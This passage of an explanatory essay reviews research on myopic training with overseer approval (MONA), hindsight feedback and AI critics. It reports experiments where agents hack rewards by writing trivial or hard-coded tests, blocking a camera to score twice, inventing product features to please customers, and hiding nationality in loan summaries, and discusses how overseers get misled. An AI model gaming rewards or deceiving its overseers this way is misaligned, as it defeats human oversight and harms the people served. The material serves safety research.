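The experiment is good evidence that crediting later rewards to earlier steps can destroy an attribute the overseer doesn't rate. It is less clear whether the attribute is safe without that credit. Filan asked Lindner why a MONA agent wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and should get full marks.

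Lindner answered that if the rater judged only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would get about the same reward, so nothing in training would move the model away from its original habit of writing reasonable tests. Filan didn't find this obvious, because trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest. Lindner then said that the rater probably wasn't judging correctness alone. It seemed to have some preference for thorough tests, although nobody had asked it to prefer them, and he thought this was probably the main reason for MONA's success.

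The rater's instructions left some room for such a preference. They described the final score as the tests' "overall quality and effectiveness", although it was supposed to be a plain average of points for validity and correctness. Lindner considers such a rater realistic, since a person who can't judge tests perfectly would still find ten identical ones strange. He also pointed out that both methods used the same rater, so its preferences can't explain why only ordinary RL led to hacking. The rater's preferences could still explain why the MONA agents' tests were good.

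If the rater did value coverage, then coverage wasn't fully omitted from the approval that the MONA agents were maximizing. The team didn't try a rater that judged only correctness. With such a rater, coverage might well decline even under MONA, because difficult tests are easier to get wrong. In the capitalization problem, the MONA agent's longest test used a five-word sentence, and its expected output was incorrect. A rater judging only correctness would mark that test down but give full marks to ten copies of an easy one. Correctness and coverage would then be negatively correlated, and selecting for approval would reduce coverage without any multi-step plan.

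This test would require little new equipment. The dataset includes a solution for each problem, so a computer could check each expected output against it without introducing a language model's preferences. If the MONA agents kept writing varied tests, that would support Lindner's view that training preserves good habits when the reward doesn't favor changing them. Filan worries that if preparing a hack earned as much reward as normal behavior, the result would depend on what the model happened to try first.

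### Noisy approval in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues tested lower-quality approval in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends after 50 steps or as soon as a camera detects a box going in. But an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can put both boxes in the hole and earn 2 points.

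In place of a human overseer, the researchers worked out a policy that does the task as intended and used its future reward as the approval. This policy never takes advantage of a blocked camera, so the agent gets no extra approval for blocking it. The agent learned the intended behavior with exact approval and a one-step optimization horizon, meaning that training took into account only one step of future reward. When the researchers lengthened the horizon enough to include both the blocking and the payoff, the agent began to hack.

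To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random errors, averaging zero, to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons that produced good behavior. The range stayed fairly wide, though, and Lindner told Filan that noise did much less damage than he had expected.

The errors could be very large compared with the information in the approval. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so one step of progress changes exact approval by only about 0.01 or 0.02, whereas the errors in one test had a standard deviation of 0.9. Over a single step, approval that noisy is close to a random number. An agent with a longer horizon can also see the real 1-point reward for a box, so its success is weak evidence of the approval's quality. Very noisy approval did add some risk, because agents that received it hacked more than agents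 that received no approval.

The results don't settle what omission would do, because the researchers drew the errors at random, without regard to whether a position led toward a blocked camera. On average, the errors favored harmful positions no more than harmless ones, which is the benign case of $r = 0$ in the correlation calculation.

An overseer's blind spot can also favor harm. Suppose the overseer doesn't know what the camera is for and likes the spare box to be in the bottom row, out of the agent's way. A box in the bottom row can also block the camera, so the overseer's error would favor the harmful positions in every episode, for the same reason each time.

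Lindner called random noise "a pretty benign noise model" and said that a systematic bias could be more of a problem. He told Filan he doesn't expect human biases to favor the groundwork for a hack, though he regards the question as open. He thinks this partly because people can correct their biases when somebody points them out, which he said might be a crux. An engineer could easily point out corrosion to an overseer who had ignored it, but nobody could point out the sealant's harm because nobody knows about it.

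Another Camera Dropbox test supports the defenders more clearly. An agent may not learn a hack either because training doesn't reward the hack or because the agent never discovers it. To distinguish these, Farquhar and colleagues began training with an agent that always hacked. Under MONA, it switched to the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that the agent already knows, once the overseer's approval favors the intended behavior.

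### Learned approval

The exact approval in these tests came from a policy the researchers trained with the correct reward, which nobody would have in practice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced the exact approval with approval from trained models.

| Training method | Hacking | Intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
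| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

Only the bottom row is new. The other two use data the MONA team released, so they confirm what the published files contain but don't independently repeat the training. Heath's own runs were short, and most used a single random seed.

The agent in the bottom row mostly failed at the task. Its zero for hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced either the intended behavior or hacking.

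Even a long and successful run would not have tested omission, because the overseer's value model already included the hack and penalized it. Heath trained one model to predict the probability of intended behavior and another to predict the probability of hacking, then used the difference as approval. Heath's code also includes a deliberately misspecified form of approval, which could be closer to an omission, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

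Other follow-up work has been slow to appear. In the discussion below their announcement, Farquhar and colleagues said that the core team had moved on to other projects and wouldn't be testing MONA on more realistic tasks in the near future. They had tried such tasks at the start, but found it very hard to get multi-step RL to work on language models at all. In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

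### What the defenders concede

MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test input and returned the expected output instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and fix, but somebody still has to notice them first. Fixes can also have side effects. The length penalty probably strengthened the ordinary RL agents' preference for already sorted lists, because returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

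This concession covers Plan B because it is a single-step hack. The defenders' argument that accidents are less dangerous concerns harms that an agent could have pursued over several steps, so it does not apply to the decision to skip a coating.

Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that humans can't follow. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, and people recognized it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the designers want the agent to win. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling move could be brilliant or could exploit the error, and the overseer may be unable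 to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought move 37 was a weaker example than it seems. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it fairly quickly, and Lee Sedol took it seriously when he returned to the board. Filan thought better examples were opening moves that look bad until somebody plays out the next ten moves. Lindner replied that a team of experts debating a move might approve of it, since people are much better at evaluating ideas than at inventing them. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to carry it out.

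Value that the overseer doesn't model doesn't affect what the agent learns, which explains both the lost benefits and the avoided hacks. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They developed it for much more capable systems, whose hacks people might be unable to detect or correct.

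Finally, Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee. An agent's goals may differ from what training rewarded, and it could choose an action that commits its future self to those goals. Each step toward a disastrous hack could also look best to the overseer. They think this is very unlikely to happen by chance, but they couldn't prove it, because even simple claims about optimization horizons have counterexamples. In one counterexample, two paths have the following rewards.

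| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step takes the upper path. An agent that counts two steps gets totals of −9 for the upper path and 9 for the lower, so it takes the lower path and ends up at −91, worse off for having looked further ahead. The one-step agent succeeds only because the first reward happens to be higher on the better path. If the signs of the first rewards were reversed, it would choose the lower path too.

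Ruling out such cases requires assuming that what looks good early usually turns out well. Lindner said that the team never found assumptions it was happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward equals the previous one plus a random change that averages zero. If Plan B is 15 better than Plan A in its first year, then under this assumption it is expected to be 15 better in each later year. The value that a one-year forecast omits would then correlate positively with approval, and selecting for approval would be safe on average. Deferred maintenance violates the assumption because the saving in the first year causes the leaks in the fifth.

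## The case that a mistaken forecast still rewards harmful plans

Critics of approval accept that a MONA agent gets no credit for anything after the current step. They object that the overseer's rating already depends on the future the overseer imagines, and that training rewards whatever looks good in it.

### The imagined future

Richard Ngo made this objection in 2020, in a post arguing against myopic training. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI agent writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue, including its pro-AI propaganda. The overseer may like the imagined book because the propaganda is persuasive, or because the book will clearly sell and the overseer doesn't recognize the propaganda. In both cases the overseer rates the first paragraph highly, and training reinforces the plan behind it.

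In the first case, imagining the propaganda changes the overseer's judgment. In the second, the overseer's judgment is intact and its sales forecast is correct, but the overseer leaves out the book's effect on readers, just as the forecast for Plan B left out the corrosion.

Ngo defends the first case against the objection that nobody imagines a book in enough detail to be persuaded by it. An overseer with such vague forecasts, Ngo argues, couldn't train a very capable agent either. For example, if the agent is building a rocket in simulation, the overseer has to foresee, months ahead in simulated time, that the rocket will need a particular bolt in order to reward the agent for making it. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends on fine detail more than persuasion does, so an overseer who can foresee the need for the bolt can probably foresee the propaganda well enough to be persuaded by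 it.

This seems too strong, because people can often recognize a good plan without working out its details. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as great even though he wouldn't have had the idea himself. An overseer that judges plans this way is harder to manipulate through imagined details, but it is also more likely to approve a harmful plan because it hasn't examined the details.

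Defenders also argue that an error in approval does less damage than an error in a reward for results, because the overseer can correct it at the next step. In the discussion below their announcement, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link. Since the overseer can see what the agent has already done, it would then approve going back and clicking the "Book" link, so the agent would be slightly inefficient.

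Ngo responds to this kind of argument that the error in the process that produces the ratings is what matters, even if it affects few actions. The restaurant overseer can see that the wrong page has opened, but an overseer looking at a finished pipe sees no sign of the sealant reaction.

### Best-scoring plans and learnable plans

Lindner agreed with Filan that under myopic training the best-scoring policy might still carry out a harmful multi-step plan, but he doubted that training would find that policy. Training moves between similar policies by following local improvements in the rating, so it may never reach the one with the highest score. In his view, Ngo's argument starts with a model that already plans far ahead and tries to outwit its overseers.

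An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose an overseer rates whole books, and propaganda affects its opinion only when a book contains five passages of it. Each passage makes the book a little worse and lowers its score by 1 point, but the five together add 20, so a book with all five scores 15 points more than an honest one. A book with one passage scores 1 point less than an honest one, and a book with two scores 2 less, so training that adds one passage at a time will never reach five.

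Now suppose Plan A gives each pipe five layers of protective coating, and each layer the agent skips saves 3 this year. Approval rises by 3 with each skipped layer, for a total of 15 if the agent skips all five. Because each skipped layer improves the rating, training leads the agent to leave the pipes bare, even if it doesn't know it has an overseer.

But an agent could write all five passages at once only if it understood how the overseer would react. Ngo's manipulation case therefore requires a capable agent that reasons about its overseer, while the omission case requires only selection. Lindner's distinction is a good reply to the manipulation case but doesn't address the omission case.

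Even for the first, it may not hold forever. Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents that commit their future selves to a goal, a concern they draw largely from discussions such as Ngo's post. Training doesn't reward such a commitment, but they say that an agent selected for doing well in other ways might also be the sort that makes one. A commenter on their announcement compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation maximizes its own utility and can leave the costs to the next. The researchers replied that the overseer is supposed to prevent such conflicts, but that a bad enough overseer could fail to.

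Filan tried to construct a story in which manipulation arises from selection alone, though he admitted that it was unrealistic. An agent that makes chemicals accidentally produces one that is mildly neurotoxic and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs-up. That future thumbs-up seems like a good sign, so the overseer gives one now. A slightly more toxic batch then gets a slightly better rating, and training continues toward more toxic batches.

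Lindner did not dispute the story on its own terms, but asked how often an action that earns approval today would happen to prepare a later hack. Filan replied that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the later thumbs-up is the reason the overseer approves of the chemical. Lindner later pointed out that judging in advance has an advantage, since an overseer who foresees taking a drug and then approving of it has grounds for suspicion while its judgment is still clear. That protection is lost if the overseer gives a rating only after taking the drug.

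That is a real benefit of approval, but it depends on the drug appearing in the forecast.

### Three levels of foresight

Filan's discussion with Lindner led him to a more general account of when approval fails. It depends on whether the overseer foresees a plan's payoff and whether it also foresees the bad way the plan achieves it. The water-utility agent from the first section illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Moving the pressure sensors costs 1 in labor. It lets the agent save 10 next summer by skipping repairs, and the unrecorded outages do 30 in damage. Leaving the sensors in place gets a rating of 0.

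| What the overseer foresees | Rating for moving the sensors | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the payoff nor the damage | −1 | Leaves them |
| The payoff only | −1 + 10 = 9 | Moves them |
| Both the payoff and the damage | −1 + 10 − 30 = −21 | Leaves them |

An overseer is safe here if it has either no foresight or complete foresight. Filan compared this to the bell-curve meme, in which the least and most intelligent people agree and the person between them is wrong. Better forecasts can therefore make an overseer more dangerous for a while, if it learns to predict payoffs before it learns to predict what produces them.

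In the middle row, myopic training favors the same choice as ordinary RL. Ngo's post contains a formula that shows why. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state, then ordinary RL has the same best-scoring policy when its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The formula subtracts the approval for the best next action, and ordinary RL adds it back when it credits the current action with later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the overseer rates skipping repairs 10 in summer. For the overseer in the middle row, the reward for moving the sensors is 9 − 10, or −1, and the reward for skipping repairs is 10. These are the labor cost and the payoff, the same rewards ordinary RL would have used.

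For the overseer who foresees neither consequence, the formula's reward for moving the sensors is −1 − 10 = −11. This cancels the summer payoff, so the agent leaves the sensors alone. The formula therefore doesn't show that approval is always as dangerous as ordinary RL. It applies to any set of ratings, including random ones, and the danger depends on how much of the payoff the overseer has included in them. Ngo also limits the equivalence to cases where the agent can't tamper with its own training.

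Lindner accepted the three levels but doubted that the middle one is common. An overseer at that level would have to be very good at predicting the future and still not realize that the path was bad, and he couldn't think of convincing stories in which that happens. Filan said the likelihood of the middle level depends on how the overseer arrives at its approval, and that he hadn't meant it was the most likely case. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could end up at the middle level.

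His doubt is reasonable for the sensors, but much less so for an ordinary saving such as a skipped coating or a faster sealant. The overseer foresees that saving, which puts the case in the bottom row of the table if the overseer also counts the damage and in the middle row if it doesn't. These are single-step hacks, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent, but they show that the middle case doesn't require unusual skill at prediction.

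### Optimizers with unpredictable methods

Filan described another example of the middle case, in which the overseer thinks carefully and makes no obvious mistake. An agent might set up an optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, or tell another person to do a job. The overseer can check the goal the agent has given this optimizer or person and correctly predict that they will achieve it. But the overseer can't predict their methods, so it can't tell whether those methods will be harmful.

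Suppose the water agent proposes a contract that pays a company for every mile of pipe it restores to full pressure. The overseer reads the contract, agrees that full pressure is worth paying for, and correctly expects the company to deliver it. After signing, the company compares thousands of methods and chooses the cheapest, which uses the new sealant. If savings and hidden damage are correlated above the threshold from the correlation calculation, a more thorough search makes the expected result worse.

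Myopic optimization doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the agent gets credit for in training. The company earns its money over years and can plan that far ahead. Lindner recommends the largest step in which designers don't think the model can cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they can't recover from. Delegation also makes that step size harder to choose, because signing a contract takes one short step but can start a decade of work.

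Filan considered a rule under which the overseer never approves the creation of further optimizers. But many things are optimizers, and he suggested that even talking with friends is a bit like creating one. A utility that could never hire a contractor or run a scheduling program would get little maintenance done. A narrower rule could require the contract to list the permitted materials. That would work for the protective coating, since the overseer knows to ask for it, but the list would probably include the sealant.

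Lindner replied that by approving the optimizer because of its goal, the overseer has brought the outcome reward forward, in effect declaring in advance that anything that achieves the goal is good. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said designers have to avoid it, but he didn't think his team had a general solution.

This concession is significant because overseers would have to notice whenever they had started reasoning that "it will achieve the goal, so it must be fine", and busy managers reason that way very often.

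If the agent sometimes proposes contracts, and contracts with sensible goals get high ratings, training will make it propose more of them. The agent doesn't need to understand its overseer or intend any harm. But the company must be good at finding cheap methods, so the danger grows with the capability of whatever the agent can delegate to.

### Approval based on track record

An overseer can also approve an action because similar actions turned out well before. This can bring back the risks of rewarding results, even if the overseer never waits to see how the current action turns out. Christiano raised this problem for approval-directed agents in an online discussion about how to design rewards. He wrote that reasoning from past results is too important to leave out, and that an overseer who refuses to use it makes its agent less competitive.

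Farquhar and colleagues rule out one version of this by requiring that approval not include rewards for individual steps that somebody has worked out backwards from outcomes. An overseer's general experience is harder to exclude. An engineer who approves a sealant because it held up on last year's pipes isn't using the outcome of the current job, so Theorem 3.1 still applies and the agent gains nothing by influencing the next rating. But the engineer's opinion still comes from past results, and only from those that somebody measured.

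Suppose a utility has 25 new maintenance methods that each save the same amount of labor. Five are simply more efficient, and the other 20 skimp on something that matters. Ten of those 20 cause leaks that the utility records within a year, and the other ten cause leaks that appear later or in places without sensors. After a year, the overseer stops approving any method with recorded leaks.

Fifteen methods remain, and ten of them are harmful, so the share of harmful methods has fallen from 80% to 67%. Checking track records also eliminated methods whose leaks nobody could have explained in advance, which forecasting can't do. But all fifteen remaining methods have clean records. Using them on more pipes with the same sensors and the same one-year review will make the overseer more confident in all of them, including the ten harmful ones.

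A commenter in the discussion with Christiano gave a similar example. Someone with an imperfect detector of attacks on a computer network tries various ways to protect the network. One of them happens to make the detector report no attack even when there is one. Judging by results, that person would conclude that the method works and use it much more.

Christiano said earlier in the exchange that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they get unlucky or run a very powerful search. This suggests approving an action only when it has both a good record and a known explanation. Requiring an explanation would probably expose the false success with the detector, because nobody could say how the method stopped any attacks. It would also rule out some useful actions that work for reasons nobody knows yet, and it would do little to stop approval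 of the sealant, since any engineer can correctly explain why it saves labor.

The commenter replied that an overseer who relies on past results doesn't always understand why its decisions work, and that people run the same risk when they decide for themselves. This criticism assumes less about the agent than the critics' other arguments do. The person with the misleading detector has no AI agent and goes wrong just by trying several methods and keeping the one with the best measurement.

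## The case for showing overseers more of the consequences

If an overseer approves harmful plans because its forecast omits some consequences, more information could help. Before rating an action, the overseer could watch a simulation of the consequences, ask a critic to look for gaps in the forecast, or consult a prediction market. It could also study how earlier actions turned out. Any of these can help the overseer account for harms it would have missed, but some also give the agent a reason to make bad results look good, an incentive that approval is meant to remove.

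### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes well-rated answers more common. The rater typically gives the rating before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such a rating depends on the rater's prediction of the future, so a chatbot can raise it by making the rater too optimistic. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates what a user would do with the advice and what would follow. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating, called hindsight feedback.

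They tried the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knows the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

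In the partial hindsight version, the customer learns only whether the product they bought meets the requirement. A large language model played the customers and usually also simulated the outcomes. The results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, were as follows.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
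| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction was almost at the top of the scale, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Even a weak simulator removed most of the harm.

Liang and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots and rated it right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

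| Feedback used in training | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly equal, so people couldn't tell the better adviser from the worse one until they saw what their purchase was like. This is good evidence that a rating given too early can contain none of the relevant information, at least when the chatbot is the customer's only source.

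Hindsight may not help as much in every kind of training. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained a small language model on scores for its individual steps, both with and without information about later outcomes in the scoring. The model solved 77 of 128 tasks before training. After six updates, it solved 70 with the hindsight information and 72 without it. A single run with so few updates is too little evidence to settle the question.

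### What a simulator can reveal

Much of the harm in the shopping task came from false claims about a feature the customer already cared about, and hindsight showed that the claims were false. A simulation can also help an overseer that forgets about corrosion, even though nobody has lied to it. If the simulation runs for ten years and shows leaks from the fifth year on, it corrects the rating just as a longer forecast horizon would.

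Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that comes from stopping a simulation early. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and the simulation runs for $N$ steps beyond the advice. The measured difference in utility between two policies is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but it can shrink slowly. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-year simulation leaves a worst-case error of about 11 times the range of one year's reward. Reducing it to one year's range takes a 58-year simulation. In most cases the error will be much smaller than this worst case, and a ten-year simulation is easily long enough to show pipes that start to leak in year five.

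The bound covers only consequences that occur after the simulation ends. It assumes the simulation is accurate up to that point, which is not true in the sealant case.

A simulator can still reveal consequences its builders never thought of, provided it models the processes that cause them. Engineers who model water pressure don't list every way a closed valve might affect a distant street, because they can calculate the effects from equations. Similarly, a simulator with enough chemistry could produce the reaction between the sealant and the lining before anyone had thought of it. It will never do so if its builders simply coded a sealed pipe as a pipe that doesn't leak. Someone also has to check the state of the lining in the output or include it in what the rater sees.

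The simulator in the shopping task had an easier job, since a table already listed every feature that could matter.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are less dangerous than errors in a rater's expectations, because the simulator doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot can't benefit from distorting it. This is a good argument about lying, but a simulator that leaves out the sealant reaction makes the same error, in the same direction, for every plan that uses the sealant. An agent that searches for high ratings will find those plans without distorting anything.

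One of Liang and colleagues' failure cases shows how a customer can miss a chatbot's omission even with partial hindsight. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, Option B had them and cost $770, and Option C cost $584 but its racks were unspecified. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only Option A was suitable, so the customer bought it and overpaid by $180. Partial hindsight would have confirmed that Option A's racks were adjustable but shown nothing about Option B. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight can still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. They also tested full hindsight, which shows the customer everything, but a simulation's designers can provide that only if they know what information to include.

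### When results replace the rater's forecast

In response to this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight may reduce flattering or misleading users, which they regard as single-step reward hacking. But they object that ratings based on outcomes bring back multi-step hacking. For future superhuman models, they think it will be safer to keep basing ratings on forecasts and fix single-step hacks by other means.

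Their evidence comes from an invented lending task in which a language model first summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. A second model penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

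Ordinary RL exceeded that limit, and MONA roughly reached it. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The penalty for mentioning nationality made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalizing them, and ordinary RL behaved much as before.

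The researchers then changed how the summary earned approval. Originally, a language model rated the summary directly. In the new version, a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which was no longer being trained, read the summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision was correct. Because the frozen copy decided in the agent's place, the agent had no reason to cooperate with its future self, but nationality still influenced the decisions.

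A further test helps explain why. When the researchers gave a frozen decision-maker summaries from early in ordinary RL training, it did almost as well as the agent did. The agent gained a large advantage from making the decision itself only later in training. The early hack therefore worked on a decision-maker that had never learned to take part in it, so approval based on that decision-maker's results also rewards the hack.

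This is strong evidence against scoring an action by its simulated result, but weaker evidence against hindsight as Liang and colleagues use it. In the loan experiment, a program compared each decision with a label that did not cover unfair treatment, and nobody judged the outcome. An overseer with a list of decisions sorted by nationality would have seen the pattern immediately. But the overseer would have had to think of sorting them that way, and an agent whose approval depended on such a list would have an incentive to make the list look fair.

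### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build approval, from the one they consider safest to ordinary RL. The first column below gives their list, and the other two apply it to omitted harms. The third column assumes that the overseer rewards whatever the chosen method predicts or observes.

| Basis of approval | Omitted harms it could reveal | Incentive it restores |
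|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Harms it notices while planning the later steps | None to control later results, though the agent still gains by persuading the overseer |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Harms it expects from the agent's likely next steps | To propose convincing plans that the overseer could not have made or carried out |
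| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a market, makes the forecast | Harms that specialists know about | To prepare hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't recognize |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator | Harms that the simulator models and the overseer sees | To steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in an accurate simulator | The same, including harms from the agent's own later actions | To carry out any multi-step hack that works in the simulator |
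| 6. The agent finishes the task in the real world | Any harm that happens and gets measured before the episode ends | To carry out any multi-step hack |

The first method is very restrictive because the overseer approves only steps it could build on. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. With either method, the overseer catches corrosion only if it looks far enough ahead, and neither method helps with the sealant.

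The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment is an example of the fourth method. Hindsight feedback is close to it, because the simulated customer who gives the rating also finishes the task by choosing what to buy. The method blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not those the overseer might complete without realizing it.

Under the fifth method, a gap in the simulator can be helpful or harmful. If the simulator has no pressure sensors, the agent can't learn to cheat by moving them, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a modest safety benefit. But the agent also can't learn to avoid the sealant reaction if the simulator leaves it out, because the agent is never penalized for the harm.

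Ordinary RL is the only one of the six that could reveal the sealant reaction when nobody knows about it and no market or simulator accounts for it. But a year-long episode is too short to reveal even the corrosion.

So the safer a method is, the fewer omitted harms it tends to reveal. But a good market or research team, third on the list, may reveal harms that a poor simulator would miss, without first letting the agent act out a hack. Nobody has measured this trade-off in a realistic setting. Farquhar and colleagues left that to future work, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* began to measure it, but only in a grid world.

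The MONA team thinks it is probably safe to show the overseer the immediate effect of each action. For an agent that books restaurant tables, Farquhar and colleagues suggested showing effects such as the page that opens after a click. This prevents simple mistakes and leaves little room for a long scheme, but it would not reveal delayed problems, such as a sealant that looks perfect for weeks before it fails.

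### Critics and debaters

An AI critic could also improve the forecast by reading a maintenance plan and naming consequences that the overseer hasn't counted. This is compatible with MONA because the agent still gets no credit for results.

A commenter on the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues proposed using debate to show overseers more of the consequences. A human rater would see the agent's work so far and two possible next steps, and AI debaters would argue about which is better until the rater chose one. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and its scores would serve as the approval. The rater would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one.

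It matters whether the overseer also hears from an opponent of the agent. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments on a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In one experiment, judges agreed with the consultant more often as the consultant became more capable, and the judges' accuracy fell. A capable agent that explains why the new sealant saves labor would probably have the same effect on an overseer who hears nobody else.

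Debate does better in some tests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.61% afterwards (p = .028). Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, which is a problem for the proposal above because an AI judge would supply most of the approval. The paper also claims that the benefit for humans carried over to related subtopics, but accuracy there rose from 50.56% to 58.43% with a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a benefit.

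*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. It also reports a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate was the most successful when the skill gap between overseer and AI system was held equal, but all four became less successful as the system grew stronger.

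An omission is harder to find than an error because there is no sentence to object to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines this problem in medical notes written by AI. It cites a test by Dahlberg and colleagues in which an AI judge reacted about half as strongly to deleted information as to altered information. The pattern held in three languages. A study by Hussain and colleagues of mental-health notes suggested the opposite, though it used a different task and measure.

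An AI reviewer may still report more problems than a person does. In a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues, which the same paper cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the reviewer may have raised many false alarms. A reviewer's results also depend heavily on its instructions. Vachhani and colleagues had one judge check the same 100 notes twice for invented content, and it reported a rate of 35.2% under one criterion and 9.1% under another.

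False alarms take up time that the overseer could have spent on a real danger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, treat missed weaknesses and unsupported criticisms as separate risks that need opposite corrections. Their system for reviewing scientific papers checks existing concerns against specific evidence, and it searches for missing ones both with and without seeing the first review. For a maintenance plan, searching without seeing the first review seems particularly useful, because a critic who has read the overseer's list of costs may check only those.

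The overseer can also come to depend on the critic's list. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence and still influence which issues human supervisors focus on. An overseer who has worked through twelve concerns about corrosion, pressure and cost may feel that the plan has been examined thoroughly and never ask about the lining.

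Even a good critic can fail when an agent chooses among many plans. Suppose a critic catches 90% of the plans that have a hidden harm and misses the others at random. If the agent considers one such plan, the plan has a 10% chance of getting past the critic. With ten such plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%, and with fifty it is above 99%. The agent will choose the one that gets through, because its rating is still 95. If the critic instead understands the reaction between sealant and lining, it catches every plan that uses the sealant, and considering more candidates doesn't help the agent. A critic that fully understands a few kinds of harm is therefore better than one that usually notices something wrong, provided the few include the kinds that matter.

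The experiments above used questions with known answers, medical notes and scientific papers, where somebody can check whether the critic was right. A claim that a new sealant will damage pipes in six years is much harder to check, so critics may well do worse on such claims than they did in the experiments.

### Experts and prediction markets

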